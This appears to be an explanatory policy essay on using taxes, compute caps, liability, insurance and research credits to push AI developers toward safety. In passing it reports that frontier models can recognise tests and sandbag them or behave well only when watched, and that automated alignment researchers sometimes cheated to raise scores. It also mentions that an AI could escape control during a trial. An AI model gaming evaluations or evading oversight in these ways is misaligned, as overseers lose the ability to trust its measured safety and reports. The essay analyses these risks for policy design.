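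Sebastian Mallaby's essay in *Foreign Affairs* raises the idea of a "risk tax", which would not have to be based on compute. *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast about the essay, describes the trilemma as the US government's need to encourage innovation, prevent a national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public. A tax on risk fits those aims better than a flat compute tax, because a developer can keep growing if it makes its systems safer. But the government would still have to choose who estimates the risk and how.

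### Paying after the harm

Liability seems to avoid the need for an estimate, because a company pays for harm after causing it, when its size is clear. The prospect of a lawsuit would give the developer the same incentive as the $500 million charge if the developer agreed with the assessors about the 1 in 10,000 chance, could pay any damages and expected the courts to make it pay in full.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show what goes wrong when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. If a developer thinks a disaster is one-tenth as likely as the assessors do, it expects to pay $50 million a year instead of $500 million. Halving the risk is then worth $25 million a year to the developer instead of $250 million.

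A charge set in advance avoids part of this problem because it uses the regulator's estimate. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, it can lead the developer to make the right decision about whether to release a system to everyone. It fails at an earlier step, when the developer decides how many people to test the system on. An optimistic developer expects good results from the trial, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and tends to include too many people. The regulator could correct the charge for this if it knew what the developer believed. But the correction is smaller for pessimists, so developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

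Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should itself set the size of the trial and then approve or withdraw the system. Their model has a single developer and assumes that withdrawing a system ends its effects. That assumption fits a product such as a social media algorithm, but not an AI system that could escape control during the trial or even before it.

Liability also fails when the harm is larger than the company's assets. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion. It can't lose more than that in court, so a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $5 trillion disaster costs it at most $100 million a year in expected damages. Halving that chance would save it at most $50 million a year. Safeguards that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save it nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. It would also pay no damages for a disaster that killed everyone,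 because no one would be left to sue.

Paying afterwards works better for ordinary harms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider and the firms can all pay for safety training. The travel agencies lose money and customers when the chatbot makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

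In this model, a minimum safety level changes nothing for firms that already exceed it. Higher fines for accidents do raise those firms' spending on safety. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety training data, doubling the cost of an accident leads a firm to use 41% more data, and accidents fall by 29%. A subsidy that halves the price of the data has the same effect on safety, but the government pays for it.

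Tsoy also finds that the model provider may do too little safety training, because the training helps every firm that uses the model but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. In the main version of Tsoy's analysis, the provider is also not liable for accidents. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, so the results support fines for frequent, moderate harms but provide little evidence about disasters.

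### Insurance as a price on risk

An insurer charges for risk before the harm occurs, so compulsory insurance could turn liability into something close to a risk-based charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when such insurance makes companies more careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

Insurance by itself makes a company less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. The insurer can counter this by charging riskier customers more, leaving customers with part of any loss, inspecting them and refusing to cover careless ones. In other industries, insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced policies to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply with safety rules only on paper or to hide information that could be used in court.

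Trout thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because companies face the weakest market penalties for those. But he expects companies to buy the right kind of cover only if the law requires it. He recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

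The premium would still be small compared with the risk. If the mutual could pay out $50 billion, a fair premium for a 1 in 10,000 chance would be $5 million a year, a hundredth of the expected harm. The power to refuse cover would matter much more, because under a mandate a developer without insurance could not operate. But the mutual would then be more like a private licensing body than a source of prices, and its owners are the companies it would have to turn down.

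*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests ways to cover more of the loss. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, would push insurers to reduce the danger instead of the legal exposure. The rest of the industry could be required to pay whatever the responsible company cannot. This would also give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, although it could do little to improve that safety without access to their systems.

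### Credits for safety research

A government could also pay for safety research directly. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for this research, modelled on the American credit for research into rare diseases, and a credit for customers who buy certified AI services. Arbel argues that credits are easier to pass than penalties and would influence how companies divide resources they already have. To illustrate the need, he notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured and later gave the team 1% to 2%.

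Unlike a risk-based charge, which rewards results, a credit rewards spending. With a 20% credit, a developer that spends $100 million on safety gets $20 million back whether or not the research works. A credit also again requires the government to define safety research. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy and AI governance as well as alignment, so a company could claim the credit for work that does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

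Arbel accepts that safety spending is hard to tell from capability spending. He replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make little sense. That is fair for elaborate schemes, but relabelling a project takes almost no effort. He also reports that many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is, which matters for every proposal in this section. An assessor who relied on them could lower a developer's charge because its model had become more capable.

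### Research that follows the score

Economists call the underlying difficulty the multitask problem, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. When an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers who are paid more when test scores rise, for example, may spend less time on what the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the employer may do better with a small bonus, or none.

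Suppose the developer can afford one of two safety projects:

| Project | Effect on estimated risk | Effect on actual risk | Saving on the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on situations like those in the assessors' tests | Falls by 50% | Falls by 10% | At least $250 million |
| Study how the model behaves when it believes no one is watching | Falls by 5% | Falls by 40% | At least $25 million |

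The charge leads the developer to choose the training, although the study would reduce actual risk four times as much. The lower charge also causes a rebound. With an elasticity of 2, the developer uses 1.78 times as much effective compute, so actual harm rises to 1.6 times its earlier level (1.78 × 0.9). Under a plain compute tax, the developer might have done neither project, but it would not have expanded. A risk-based charge with a bad enough estimate is therefore more dangerous than a tax that ignores safety.

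The estimate can steer research well even if it is inaccurate, as long as it falls when the actual risk falls. If the assessors thought a disaster was ten times as likely as it was, the charge would be $5 billion and the developer would build much less, but it would still prefer the projects that reduced the risk most.

Random errors also become a problem if developers can choose their assessors. Suppose each assessor is equally likely to estimate the risk at half or twice its true level. A developer that asks five of them and submits the lowest estimate will pay half the proper charge 97% of the time.

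*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warns that a risk limit could encourage companies to produce low ones. Assessors have no long record of failures from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Aviation regulators have such records and understand aircraft well, so they can require that some failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

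Unlike smoke, an AI system may behave differently when it is being measured. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise some tests and deliberately do worse on them, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides a dangerous skill lowers the estimate of its capability, and one that behaves well only when it detects a test lowers the estimate of s. Developers can cause either problem unintentionally, because keeping whichever training method gets the best score may select models that are good at recognising tests.

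The charge can also discourage a developer from looking for hazards in its own systems. Suppose a $20 million study has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that would double the estimated risk, and the estimate stays the same if the study finds nothing. Doing the study raises the developer's expected bill by 30% of $500 million, or $150 million. Skipping it saves the developer money, even though any flaw would still be there.

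### Cheap progress on measured failures

Two studies from August 2026 show how AI could widen the gap between measured and unmeasured safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The automated researchers reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general capability. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

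The best methods also worked on benchmarks the automated researchers had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the improvements did not come only from fitting the test. If assessors can measure a failure well, a risk-based charge could now lead to a lot of useful research quickly.

Choosing what to work on is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs a score of 60% is hard to tell from luck.

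Together, the results suggest that AI will make it very easy to lower a score before it can reliably assess whether the score is worth lowering. A developer charged according to its score would assign its automated researchers to the ten measured failures, and probably to the next ten that assessors thought of. The harder questions would still depend on human researchers, and the charge would give the developer no incentive to assign them to those questions.

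Automated researchers can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which AI systems did alignment research. The systems sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and staff found it hard to predict when they would. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense technical changes, and people who read them often came away with a wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Under a risk-based charge, such a mistake would also reduce the developer's charge.

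### Making the estimate harder to game

The regulator could assign assessors at random, so that developers can't shop for the lowest estimate, and have them use tests that developers have never seen. Faivre and Cen argue that AI taxes can fund oversight, and 2% of this one developer's charge would provide $10 million a year for testing. But the assessors' budget should not rise with the charges they recommend, or they would gain from exaggerating risk.

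Independent assessors also need access to the systems. Mehta would count the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. In his provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of only sending it prompts. He would discount hours spent repeating what others have tried. Hours still measure effort, so a developer could log many that find little.

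A high default charge counters the incentive not to look for flaws. In Mehta's scheme, models that experts have tested less face stricter requirements, because no one knows how risky they are. In the example of the $20 million study, a similar rule could charge the developer $1 billion, the amount for a system with the flaw, until it shows that the flaw is absent. The study, which was a bad investment before, would then have a 70% chance of cutting the charge to $500 million. That is an average saving of $350 million, many times what the study costs.

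The default works only for hazards that someone has thought to ask about. It also overcharges developers whose systems are safe but hard to test. This favours designs that outsiders can inspect, which may be an advantage when the risk is catastrophic.

Rewards for disclosure could cover hazards that no one has listed. When a developer reports a new flaw, the regulator might pay the developer a reward and leave its charge unchanged for a year. If the $20 million study has a 30% chance of finding such a flaw, it breaks even with a reward of about $67 million. A developer that concealed a flaw would owe the higher charge for the whole period, plus a penalty. The reward has to stay modest, or companies might profit from building systems with flaws to report. Mehta would also let independent researchers report problems through secure channels, which helps when the developer would prefer not to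 know about them.

The regulator can also rely less on the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base decisions mainly on what a model can do, which is easier to measure, and use risk estimates to help choose the thresholds. A charge could similarly rise with measured capability and fall by fixed amounts for safeguards that independent assessors had checked, with a maximum discount of perhaps half. A developer that gamed every safety test would then still pay $250 million of the $500 million, and its bill would rise if a better algorithm made its model more capable. But a developer that already had the maximum discount would gain nothing more from making its systems safer, just as a developer gains nothing more once it meets a risk limit.

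## Deciding how the tax or cap changes as technology improves

A tax rate or cap suits the technology that exists when a government sets it, so a government that never revises it will end up with the wrong one. But if developers expect a revision whenever technology improves, they will take that into account when deciding what to research.

### Before or after the research

An inventor usually develops a new pollution-control technology and sets its price, then polluting firms decide whether to adopt it and how much to emit. *Timing and Commitment of Environmental Policy, Adoption of New Technology* (Requate 2005) compares regulators who act at different points in this sequence. A regulator can make a binding promise about the future tax or cap, called a commitment, before anyone does the research. It can also wait until the research has succeeded or failed, or until firms have adopted the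 technology.

In the earlier industry of many identical firms, in the case where damage per tonne rose with emissions, the best share of firms installing the $5 equipment was 53%. The fixed tax of $4 led every firm to install it, and fixed permits led 26% to do so. The regulator can instead let firms choose first, then set the tax equal to the damage that one more tonne does. Adoption then pays if few firms have adopted, because emissions and the tax will be high, but not if many have. Adoption settles at 53%, with a tax of $3.16.

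The regulator could get the same result by issuing 5.16 permits per firm, which would trade at $3.16. By this stage it knows the damage and the cost of abatement, so it can match any tax with a number of permits that gives the same emissions and price. An inventor who sells to many small firms can therefore expect the same income either way. Denicolò (1999), in *Pollution-Reducing Innovations under Taxes or Permits*, finds the two instruments fully equivalent if the government can adjust them after the innovation. If the government commits beforehand, taxes reward research more than permits do, provided that output after the innovation is high enough.

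The results change when there are only a few polluters, because each can influence the tax or quota that the regulator sets. Suppose the industry is a single firm, and new equipment would be worth $5.33 to society before installation costs. If the regulator sets the tax after the firm decides whether to install the equipment, installing it lowers the tax from $4 to $2.67 and saves the firm $12.44, so the firm might install equipment that costs twice what it is worth to society. If the regulator instead sets a free quota after the firm decides, installing the equipment lowers the quota from 6 tonnes to 4.67, and the firm saves only $0.89.

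Kennedy and Laplante, in *Environmental policy and time consistency*, find this pattern more generally when damage per tonne rises with emissions. When there are few firms, a regulator that adjusts a tax after adoption gives them too much incentive to adopt, while one that adjusts the supply of permits gives them too little. D'Amato and Dijkstra, in *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, study a single firm that knows its costs better than the regulator does. They likewise find that quotas reward investment less than taxes do when the regulator sets policy after the firm invests, but more when the regulator commits to a policy beforehand.

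The shrinking quota is an example of ratcheting, which means tightening a rule after firms show they can meet it more cheaply. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, each would have to expect that its own success in cutting costs could lead to a tighter rule.

### Inventors who cannot rely on the government

*Pollution permits and environmental innovation* (Laffont and Tirole, 1996) shows how a government can eliminate the reward for an invention while leaving the patent in force. Suppose 100 mills could earn amounts spread evenly from zero to $100,000 by operating, and an inventor patents a device that removes all their smoke at no cost. If mills could not operate without the device, the inventor would charge $50,000 per licence, sell 50 and earn $2.5 million.

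But the government can also let mills operate by selling them permits. Once the device exists, the government offers permits for almost nothing. The inventor has to charge even less, so every mill buys the device and nobody pollutes. Everyone else benefits, but the inventor earns almost nothing, so an inventor who foresees this does no research.

The government could commit itself by issuing 40 permits in advance and promising not to issue more. The inventor then earns the most by charging $30,000, which brings in $900,000 from 30 mills. Another 40 mills keep polluting because they already have permits, even though the device would cost nothing to install.

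Laffont and Tirole prefer options, which give holders the right to pollute if they pay a set price. With 40 options at a set price of $40,000 each, the inventor can charge each mill just under $40,000, sell to 60 mills and earn about $2.4 million, and no mill uses its option. If the research fails, the options still allow 40 mills to operate.

The government could also promise to buy the invention and license it widely. In one version of the model, if raising a dollar in tax costs society $1.30, the best price to promise is about 63% of the social gain from the invention.

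A company that sells monitoring systems to AI developers could face the same problem under a risk-based charge. Once a good system exists, the government could lower the charge on developers that don't have it, which would force the company to cut its price and so spread the system faster. The government would be tempted to do this, but it would discourage the next company from developing a system.

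In Requate's model, the best policy is a menu of tax rates announced before the research, with one rate for success and another for failure. The inventor knows in advance which rate will follow success, and the tax still fits the resulting technology. A menu of taxes also works better than a menu of permit quantities, because an inventor can push up the permit price by selling fewer licences for the invention but cannot change a tax that the regulator has already promised.

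Requate's and Denicolò's models concern technology that makes existing production cleaner. Datta and Somanathan (2016), in *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment*, consider technology that replaces it, such as solar power in place of coal. Suppose coal power does $10 of damage per unit and, for simplicity, costs nothing to produce. Solar power costs $12, and research could reduce this to $7. Before the research, the right tax on coal is $10. Afterwards, a tax just above $7 is enough to make solar cheaper than coal, and the inventor can't charge more than the tax without losing customers to coal. An inventor who foresees this expects no profit and so does no research.

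With a quota, the government responds to cheaper solar by allowing less coal. Some customers must then buy solar, so research can be profitable. If the cost of coal power rises steeply with output, a tax can also induce research, and does so in a wider range of cases than a quota.

A safer way of building AI models would be a replacement of this kind. If the government could reset a risk-based charge after the invention, it might lower the charge until the new method could only just compete. The inventor might expect to gain more under a limit on the old method, which the government would tighten after a success.

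### A cap that follows the algorithms

In pollution control, ratcheting (tightening the rule as technology improves) is usually a fault because firms that expect it do less to make abatement cheaper. Under a compute cap, ratcheting discourages research on algorithmic efficiency. This can be an advantage, because efficiency gains weaken the cap by letting developers train more capable models with the same compute.

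Suppose the cap falls by 1% for each 1% rise in the industry's average algorithmic efficiency. The developer in the earlier examples pays $500 million a year for compute, and the cap's scarcity value is another $500 million. Under a fixed cap, a 10% gain in efficiency is worth $100 million to it. With *n* equal developers, the gain raises the industry average by 10%/n, and the cap falls by about the same percentage. So

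value of a 10% gain = 10% × ($1 billion − $500 million ÷ n)

| Number of equal developers | Fall in the cap after one developer's 10% gain | Value of the gain to that developer | Combined loss to its rivals | Value of hiding the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| 4 | 2.5% | $87.5 million | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 20 | 0.5% | $97.5 million | $47.5 million | $2.5 million |

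A sole developer saves the market price of the compute it no longer needs but loses the other $50 million, which is the extra reward the cap created. A developer that is one of four keeps three-quarters of that extra reward, and one of 20 keeps 95%.

If all four developers make the same gain, the cap falls by about 10% and each ends up with only $50 million. No developer can prevent this by stopping its own research, because the others' progress would still lower its cap. The index therefore limits effective compute much better than it discourages efficiency research. A compute tax that rose by 1% for each 1% gain in average efficiency would give the same figures.

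A cap tied to average efficiency also fails to restrain a developer that pulls ahead. If one of four developers doubles its efficiency and the others don't improve, the average rises by 25% and the cap falls by 20%. The leader's effective compute is then 60% higher than before. With 20 developers, it is 90% higher.

The government could instead lower each developer's cap according to that developer's own efficiency, which would put all of them in the first row of the table. This would remove the extra reward completely and hold back the leader, but hiding a 10% gain would be worth $50 million a year to every developer instead of $12.5 million to one of four developers.

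A developer could hide algorithmic progress without much difficulty, by keeping its best model for internal use or training its public models with older methods. If all developers faced the same cap, its rivals would have little reason to expose it, because the cap would fall for them too. Barnett, who proposes a ban on large training runs with a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve, suggests that governments track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would help less once AI systems did most of the research.

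### Safety research needs the opposite promise

Under a risk-based charge, ratcheting is again a problem because it discourages research that would lower the charge. Suppose a developer can spend $600 million on research that would halve its $500 million annual charge for five years, saving $1.25 billion. If the government tightened the rule in response after one year, the developer would save only $250 million. The research is therefore worth doing only if the developer thinks the chance of that is below 65%.

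The government might do this without intending to punish anyone, for example if it wants steady revenue and raises the rate whenever the average charge falls. A sole developer that halved its risk would then pay the same $500 million as before. If it were one of four equal developers, it would still save $214 million a year, and if it were one of 20, it would save $244 million. Any revision of a risk-based charge should therefore apply to the whole industry, because revising each developer's rate after its own success would take back the reward for the research the charge is meant to encourage.

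A charge of one dollar per dollar of expected harm can stay the same as safety techniques improve, because a better technique lowers a developer's expected harm but doesn't change the damage done by each dollar of it. Kennedy and Laplante find that when each tonne of emissions does the same damage however much firms emit, the best tax doesn't change after firms adopt a new technology, but the best number of permits does. A regulator using the tax therefore has no reason to break its promise about the rate.

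A government can still change the rate for political reasons. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, point out that a high carbon tax may persuade firms to invest in clean technology, after which the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes. Firms that expect this do not invest. An AI developer would likewise not pay for safeguards if it expected the government to drop the charge and let careless rivals pay nothing. Hepburn and colleagues propose handing the decision to an independent body, as many governments have done with interest rates.

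A standard can also fail because firms avoid the research that would make a stricter one practical. Requate describes a model by Olivier Cadot and Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné in which the government wants a stricter standard but cannot credibly impose it until the technology exists, so firms can avoid it by not developing the technology. The model's solution is to reward progress by making the stricter standard less likely as firms reach each stage of development. For AI, a government could threaten strict limits on deployment and relax the threat as developers showed, for example, that they could detect deception.

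Under Jakub Pachocki's proposal for limits on pretraining loss, as Kaplan describes it, developers would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. As with Requate's menu, developers would know in advance what success in safety research would bring. The reward is permission to build a more capable model, so the milestones need to be hard enough that the public is still safer afterwards.

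### A schedule, an index or expert judgement

A government can revise the tax or cap in three main ways. It can write future values into the law, tie the value to a measurement, or let experts decide.

Developers cannot change a fixed schedule by hiding progress, but the schedule depends on a forecast. Suppose a law cuts the cap by two-thirds each year because legislators expect efficiency to triple. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead, the effective compute allowed under the cap will be 37 times as high after three years. If efficiency only doubles each year, the effective compute allowed will fall to 30% of its original level over the same period. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that errors of this size are quite possible.

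An automatic index doesn't require a forecast, but it does require an accurate measure of efficiency. If efficiency triples each year and the index records only a doubling, effective compute at the cap will still grow 3.4-fold in three years. Experts with discretion to adjust the tax or cap can respond to evidence that a formula doesn't cover, such as a new training method. However, their decisions are harder for developers to predict, and developers can lobby them.

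| Rule | Sign that it has become too loose | Sign that it has become too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Models trained at the cap improve every year on the same tests | New models trained at the cap do worse than last year's |
| Automatic index | Measured efficiency stops rising, but models keep improving on tests outside the index | The index jumps after developers train for its tests, with no improvement elsewhere |
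| Expert discretion | The number stays the same for years after the experts' own reports call for a lower one | The rule tightens whenever a developer reports a success, and developers stop reporting |

A sensible compromise for a compute cap would be to lower it on a default schedule and correct that schedule only on dates set in advance. *Tax Adjustment Mechanism for Policy Pre-Commitment* (2017), a law review article on carbon taxes, seeks a similar compromise through a tax with a built-in mechanism to reduce uncertainty about future emissions. A compute tax could rise automatically if the capability of new models exceeded a stated path. Each correction would give developers some reason to hide progress, but less than continuous adjustment would.

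For a risk-based charge, the law could fix the rate per dollar of expected harm for several years but let assessors revise their estimates of that harm. Developers would then know how much they would save by reducing expected harm by a given amount, but they couldn't be sure what the assessors would find.

### How governments amend compute thresholds

No government has tried an indexed compute cap, but several have written compute thresholds into their rules. Developers may exceed these thresholds if they carry out duties such as testing and reporting. We can therefore use them to study how governments revise compute thresholds, but they provide little evidence about how research responds to a cap.

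The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can amend this threshold without a new law, and the Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have at least three months to object. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 30% in those three months.

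American rules have used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report larger training runs and told the Commerce Secretary to keep the technical definition up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which also ended the Secretary's role in updating the definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

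In late 2026, Anthropic's draft federal bill started a dispute over lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, he argued that the costs would be harder for smaller developers to bear than for rich laboratories. He also said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

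According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

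The two descriptions can both be true, because McCandlish did not say that every Claude model was below 10^26, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) thinks the largest ones probably exceeded it. But leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, so a regulator who wanted to index a threshold to algorithmic efficiency would not yet have the figures.

Sacks and McCandlish also worry about different kinds of progress. As chips get cheaper, more small companies can train above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms will allow more dangerous models to fit below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. No single threshold works for both problems, so a rule could combine a falling compute threshold with an exemption for companies below a certain revenue, although this would exempt a small company with an excellent algorithm.

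Even a threshold of 10^25 may be too high to catch every model above a given level of capability. If the government had lowered the 2023 threshold of 10^26 as efficiency improved, it would have reached about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026 with a threefold gain each year. With a tenfold gain each year, it would have reached about 8 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of the figure that Sacks considers too low.
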